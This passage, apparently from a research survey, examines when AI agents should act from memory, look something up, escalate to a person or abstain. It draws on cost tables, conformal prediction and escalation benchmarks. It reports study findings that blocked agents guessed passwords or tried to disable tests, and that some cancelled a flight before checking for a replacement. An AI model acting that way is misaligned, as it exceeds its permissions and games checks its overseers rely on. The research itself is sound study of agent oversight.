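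The larger SAAS agent still searched on 46 percent of the questions it could have answered without searching, compared with 83 percent for Search-R1 and 100 percent for HiPRAG. This measure leaves out necessary searches that the agent skipped, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing better and how much from searching less overall.

Other kinds of training have had mixed results. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that training on pairs of better and worse responses cut tool use by 82.8 percent and improved accuracy. But when Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 6,000 examples of answering directly when it could and calling a tool when it couldn't, its calls rose from 0.94 to 1.00 per task. Training an agent to search also doesn't seem to teach it when to give up. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Search-R1 kept searching until it ran out of actions on 45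 percent of the questions where the tool never worked.

### Does the agent miss the gap or fail to act on it?

KAware's results suggest that a model may call an unnecessary tool either because it misjudges its need or despite judging it correctly. GPT-5 called a tool in 41 percent of the tasks labelled as needing none, and in almost all of those cases it had correctly judged, when asked separately, that it needed no tool. Qwen3-max called one in 82 percent of such tasks, and in about nine out of ten of those cases it had wrongly judged that it needed one. Better judgment might therefore reduce Qwen3-max's unnecessary calls, but it would do little to reduce GPT-5's.

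Cheng and colleagues attribute most of their models' wrong choices to a failure to act on a recognised need. But they measured recognition with a probe trained on the correct labels, which shows only that the information was available, not that the model had made the right judgment and ignored it. Their probes also worked less well on TruthfulQA than on most of the arithmetic. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* instead attributes wrong choices to models misjudging what they know. Barkan and colleagues' results fit that explanation better, since their models chose almost rationally given their own estimates, but the estimates were wrong.

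Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different kinds of gap. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' test had evidence that the search had failed, and a program that counted shared words could detect the failure. Likewise, a model can detect from the size of the numbers that a multiplication is too hard to do without a calculator. In cases like these, models mostly detect the gap well enough, and the larger problem is that they fail to act on it. A rule enforced by the surrounding program can then help without changing the model.

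It is harder to tell from the question whether a model knows an ordinary fact. The model's internal signal has an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80, so an agent that always acted on it would still skip many searches it needed and make many it didn't. For missing facts, both the signal's inaccuracy and the agent's failure to act on it matter, and a rule that makes the agent follow the signal can correct only the failure to act.

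## Choosing between acting, looking up, escalating and abstaining

An agent that detects a gap in its knowledge can act from memory anyway, look something up, escalate to a person or a more capable system, or abstain. The best choice depends on how likely the agent is to be right, how serious an error would be, and how much time or money a check would take, so no single confidence cut-off suits every task.

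### What each option is worth

Suppose a correct action earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns nothing. An agent acting from memory is right with probability p. Looking something up takes k points off the score and leads to a correct action with probability r. Escalating to a person takes off e points, mostly to account for that person's time. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the person is always right.

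| Option | Average value | With L = 4, r = 0.95, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act from memory | p − (1 − p)L | 5p − 4 |
| Look up, then act | r − (1 − r)L − k | 0.65 |
| Escalate | 1 − e | 1 − e |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, acting from memory beats looking up only if p is above 0.93. If the agent couldn't look anything up or ask anyone, p would only have to exceed 0.8, the abstention threshold for a penalty of 4. Having an easy way to check therefore raises the confidence an agent needs before it relies on memory. Escalating beats looking up if its penalty is below 0.35.

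The value of a lookup depends heavily on r, dropping from 0.65 to 0.15 if r drops from 0.95 to 0.85. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey of uncertainty signals that most methods for deciding whether to call a tool ignore errors in the tool's own output. Higher stakes also make a lookup less valuable. Once L exceeds 17, a lookup that leads to a wrong action 5 percent of the time is worth less than abstaining. An agent about to delete customer records should then escalate or stop, unless it has a more reliable way to check.

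### When an imperfect detector helps

In practice, an agent has only a rough signal of p. For example, an agent might face 1,000 tasks, 200 of which involve a knowledge gap. If it acts from memory, it fails on those 200 and succeeds on the other 800. A detector flags 70 percent of the tasks with gaps and 10 percent of the others.

| Policy | Total at k = 0.1 | Total at k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0 | 0 |
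| Always look up | 650 | 450 |
| Look up flagged tasks only | 623 | 579 |
| Look up gaps only (perfect detector) | 930 | 890 |

The detector flags 140 gaps and 80 other tasks. At k = 0.1, looking up those 220 tasks earns 143 points. The agent does the other 780 from memory, gaining 720 points on the tasks it gets right and losing 240 on the 60 gaps the detector missed. The total is 623, which is less than the agent would score by looking everything up. The two policies score the same when k is about 0.135, and using the detector scores higher above that.

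The reason is that the agent is right on 92.3 percent of the unflagged tasks, just short of the 93 percent needed to justify acting from memory. At k = 0.3, the requirement falls to 89 percent. Easy, reliable lookups should therefore be routine, like checking that a package exists before installing it. Self-assessment matters most when checking takes a lot of work, such as an hour of an engineer's time. It also matters more when gaps are rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 tasks involved a gap, looking up only the flagged tasks would earn about 880 points even at k = 0.1, against 650 for looking up everything.

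*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a small model that can hand a task to a stronger one. The small model updates its estimate of its chance of success as it works, and hands the task over when that has the higher expected value. In simulations, the benefit of this approach depended on how well calibrated the estimate was. The paper leaves open whether real models' token probabilities are calibrated enough.

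### Asking for help with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, a statistical method older than language models, doesn't need calibrated probabilities. It sets the cut-off using past cases with known answers. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that use a language model to plan. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. Their method, KnowNo, has four steps:

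1. The model proposes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among the five, and the program records the probability of each.
3. Before deployment, the developer does this for a set of calibration cases in which people have marked the right option. The developer then sets a cut-off that the right option's probability reaches in the desired share of cases, with a small allowance for the size of the set.
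4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the target is 80 percent and the model gave the correct options in nine calibration cases probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. The cut-off is the value in position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, counting from the highest, which is 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks. If it gives them 0.75 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl is above it, so the robot uses that one.

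If the new case comes from the same source as the other nine, its right option is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It reaches the cut-off in eight of them, so the robot keeps the right option at least 80 percent of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then asks for help more often. In kitchen tasks with a target of 85 percent, the final plan was right 87 percent of the time with both PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5, but the robot needed help on 67 percent of tasks with PaLM-2L and 86 percent with GPT-3.5.

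The guarantee holds on average over new cases from that source, assuming the person always answers correctly. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to decide when a group of debating models should act, notes that the guarantee doesn't hold for every case or subgroup. If a fifth of instructions were ambiguous, a system could meet an 85 percent target by succeeding on 95 percent of the clear ones and 45 percent of the ambiguous ones.

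The average also includes cases where a person helped. With PaLM-2L, 13 percent of the kitchen plans failed, and the robot acted without help on 33 percent of tasks. All the failures could have been among those tasks, so up to 39 percent of its unassisted plans may have been wrong. A company that wants to know how often an agent errs when it acts alone has to measure that separately.

The guarantee no longer holds when the tasks change, because a new case is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. If a developer calibrates on simple requests and users then make harder ones, the right option will miss the cut-off more often than planned. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. This made coverage, the share of cases in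 which the method keeps the right answer, more reliable on exam questions from different subjects. But the method needs a batch of the new questions in advance and can't help much if no calibration question resembles them.

The guarantee can also fail when the tasks stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only how eight models ran, for instance their temperature or the numerical precision of their weights. They found that the usual tests can substantially overstate coverage after such a change. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a similar failure when a developer calibrates a model working alone and then lets it read other agents' answers. A company should therefore recalibrate after changing the tasks, the model's settings or what the model can read.

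### Missed and needless escalation

Without a cut-off set from data, models differ widely in when they escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan. The prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was for that kind of case, and the model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than escalate at an accuracy of about 53 percent, and GPT-5-nano at about 91 percent. Neither point is wrong in itself, because the right one depends on the costs:

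act if p > 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error)

This matches the values in the first table if the harm from an error is set to 1 + L, the difference in value between a correct action and a wrong one. If an error is four times as bad as escalating, the agent should act when its chance of being correct is above 75 percent.

When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the models' escalation rates implied that they overestimated their accuracy in 66 percent of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averages can hide large errors on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate averaged 80 percent, close to its real accuracy of 78 percent, but it was up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments.

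Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as escalating barely changed how often it made the better choice (62 percent before and 64 after). Letting it reason first didn't help on its own either, but doing both raised the figure to 79 percent. Training it on worked examples of how to weigh errors against escalating raised the figure to almost 100 percent, even on a kind of decision that was not in the training. However, the prompt supplied the accuracy figure, and without it the trained model made the better choice only about 84 percent of the time. The training taught the model to apply the rule, which is easier than estimating the accuracy itself.

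Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured both kinds of mistake on 300 database and coding tasks. In each task, they removed or obscured three to five details that an agent could not find or guess. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only those about the missing or obscured details.

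| Model | Database: gaps missed | Database: needless questions | Coding: gaps missed | Coding: needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 45% | 77% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 65% | 74% |

Every model missed many gaps and also asked many needless questions, so raising or lowering the threshold for asking would not fix both problems. Some of the questions counted as needless may have been reasonable, since the simulated person rejected anything outside the planted list. With all the details supplied, the models completed 67 to 91 percent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 1 to 39 percent when they had to ask. This drop makes their asking look worse than it was, because one missed gap was enough to fail a task. An agent with a 61 percent chance of finding each of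 four gaps would find all four only 14 percent of the time.

Agents often have to start work before they know what to ask. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 percent. An agent should therefore be free to read and explore before it decides whether to escalate, as long as it does nothing it can't undo.

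Many agents get this order wrong. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancel a traveller's flight, find no suitable replacement and only then report a problem. The researchers tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks that were identical except for one change that made acting a mistake. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5 percent of the pairs, and 13 models scored below 50 percent. An agent that always acts or always declines would score zero. About half of the pairs involve only requests for information, though, so many of the failures would not have changed anything outside the conversation.

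Agents sometimes fail to escalate because they have no clear way to do it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents software repairs blocked by obstacles only a person could remove, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. In 98.6 percent of these runs, the agent's tool results contained enough evidence of the obstacle, on average by the eighth step. The agents then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34 percent of the runs continued to the 80-step limit. Some agents guessed passwords or tried to disable tests.

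Giving agents an escalation tool, and telling them to use it for such obstacles, cut the share of runs that reached the limit to 6.7 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra used the tool most often, in 94 percent of blocked runs, and Qwen3-Coder 30B least often, in 20 percent, although an agent could also stop properly by reporting unfinished work. Agents rarely escalated needlessly. When a fault would have cleared after a few retries, they gave up in ten of about 1,600 runs, nine of them with GPT-5.6 Terra.

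### Records from deployed systems

Companies publish little about how often their agents escalate, and the available records don't show which escalations were needed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 11,069 customer service chats that Alibaba's AI agent handled under human supervision in August 2024. A separate monitoring program escalated a chat if the request exceeded the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated, and supervisors could also step in. The table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from start to finish. Customers rated chats from 1 to 5.

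| What happened | Share of chats | Change in duration | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program escalated: beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +19% | no clear change |
| Program escalated: frustrated customer | 8.6% | +41% | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −65% | −0.86 |

When the agent escalated because of its own limits, people could still rescue the chat, though this took extra time. Wang and colleagues argue that escalations for frustration worked worse because they came too late. The comparison probably exaggerates the harm, since the chats escalated for frustration were by definition going badly and the matched human chats were not. The agent is also old and handled only standard requests. Still, the figures suggest that the cost of escalating, e, rises if an agent waits until the customer is angry.

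Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13 percent) or get missing credentials or access (12 percent). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and some of those interruptions may have happened because the agent didn't ask a question it should have. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

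In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, often without seeing the whole system. But if the figure is roughly right, a company could require a person to approve every irreversible action without interrupting most of the work.

### A probe for clinical hazards

A developer could also use a probe to decide when to escalate, if the probe detects problems that the model's answers miss. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states separated the hazardous cases from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2 percent, but the model's answers flagged only 45.1 percent of the hazardous cases. Basu and colleagues subtract the second figure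 from the first and report a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

Subtracting one figure from the other isn't meaningful, because AUROC covers all cut-offs, while 45.1 percent is the share of hazards caught at one cut-off and doesn't account for false alarms. A model that flagged every case would catch 100 percent of hazards, and the same subtraction would give a gap of −1.8 points. A fairer comparison is the share of cases classified correctly, which was 96.3 percent for the probe and 70.3 percent for the answers (281 of 400).

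That 26-point gap is probably still an overestimate, because the scoring program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version of the program put the share of hazards the model flagged at 72.9 percent.

The probe may also have relied on the style of the text. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell the doctor's writing from real patient messages would be right on 80 percent of the cases. The probe's AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer, where hidden states contain little beyond the words.

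Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the model by steering its hidden states. Their best attempt recovered 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed, but made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. They suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends cases to a person, so the model wouldn't have to act on its own signal. A hospital would first need to test the probe on hazardous and harmless messages from the same source.

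### Matching the response to the gap

The right response also depends on what is missing.

| Gap | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Whether a software package exists | Look it up |
| Missing information | The weight of the dog that needs medicine | Ask the user |
| Missing permission | A folder that only an administrator can change | Escalate to someone with access |
| Faulty concept | What counts as automatic renewal of a contract | Test the agent on cases that an expert has classified, or escalate |

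Searching doesn't correct a misunderstanding. The agent that misclassified renewal clauses could already define automatic renewal correctly, so it would learn nothing new by searching for the definition. It might also misread other results. In the decision rule, r is low when the agent's concept is faulty. If r were 0.5, a lookup would be worth −1.6 points, much worse than abstaining. The agent probably wouldn't notice, because the misunderstanding also distorts its estimates of p and r.

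Agents can't be relied on to choose the right response. Models in UA-Bench often attributed their own limits to the question, and some in KAware called tools they had correctly judged unnecessary. If a developer knows which gap is likely at a given step, the program running the agent can enforce the response, for example by checking every package name against the registry or refusing to calculate a dose without the patient's weight.

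To detect a faulty concept, the program can send an expert a sample of the agent's decisions. This takes little of the expert's time if the fault is common. If the agent misclassifies 30 percent of renewal clauses, a random sample of ten will include at least one error 97 percent of the time. If it misclassifies only 5 percent, the chance is 40 percent, so the sample should include extra clauses of the kinds that are easiest to confuse.
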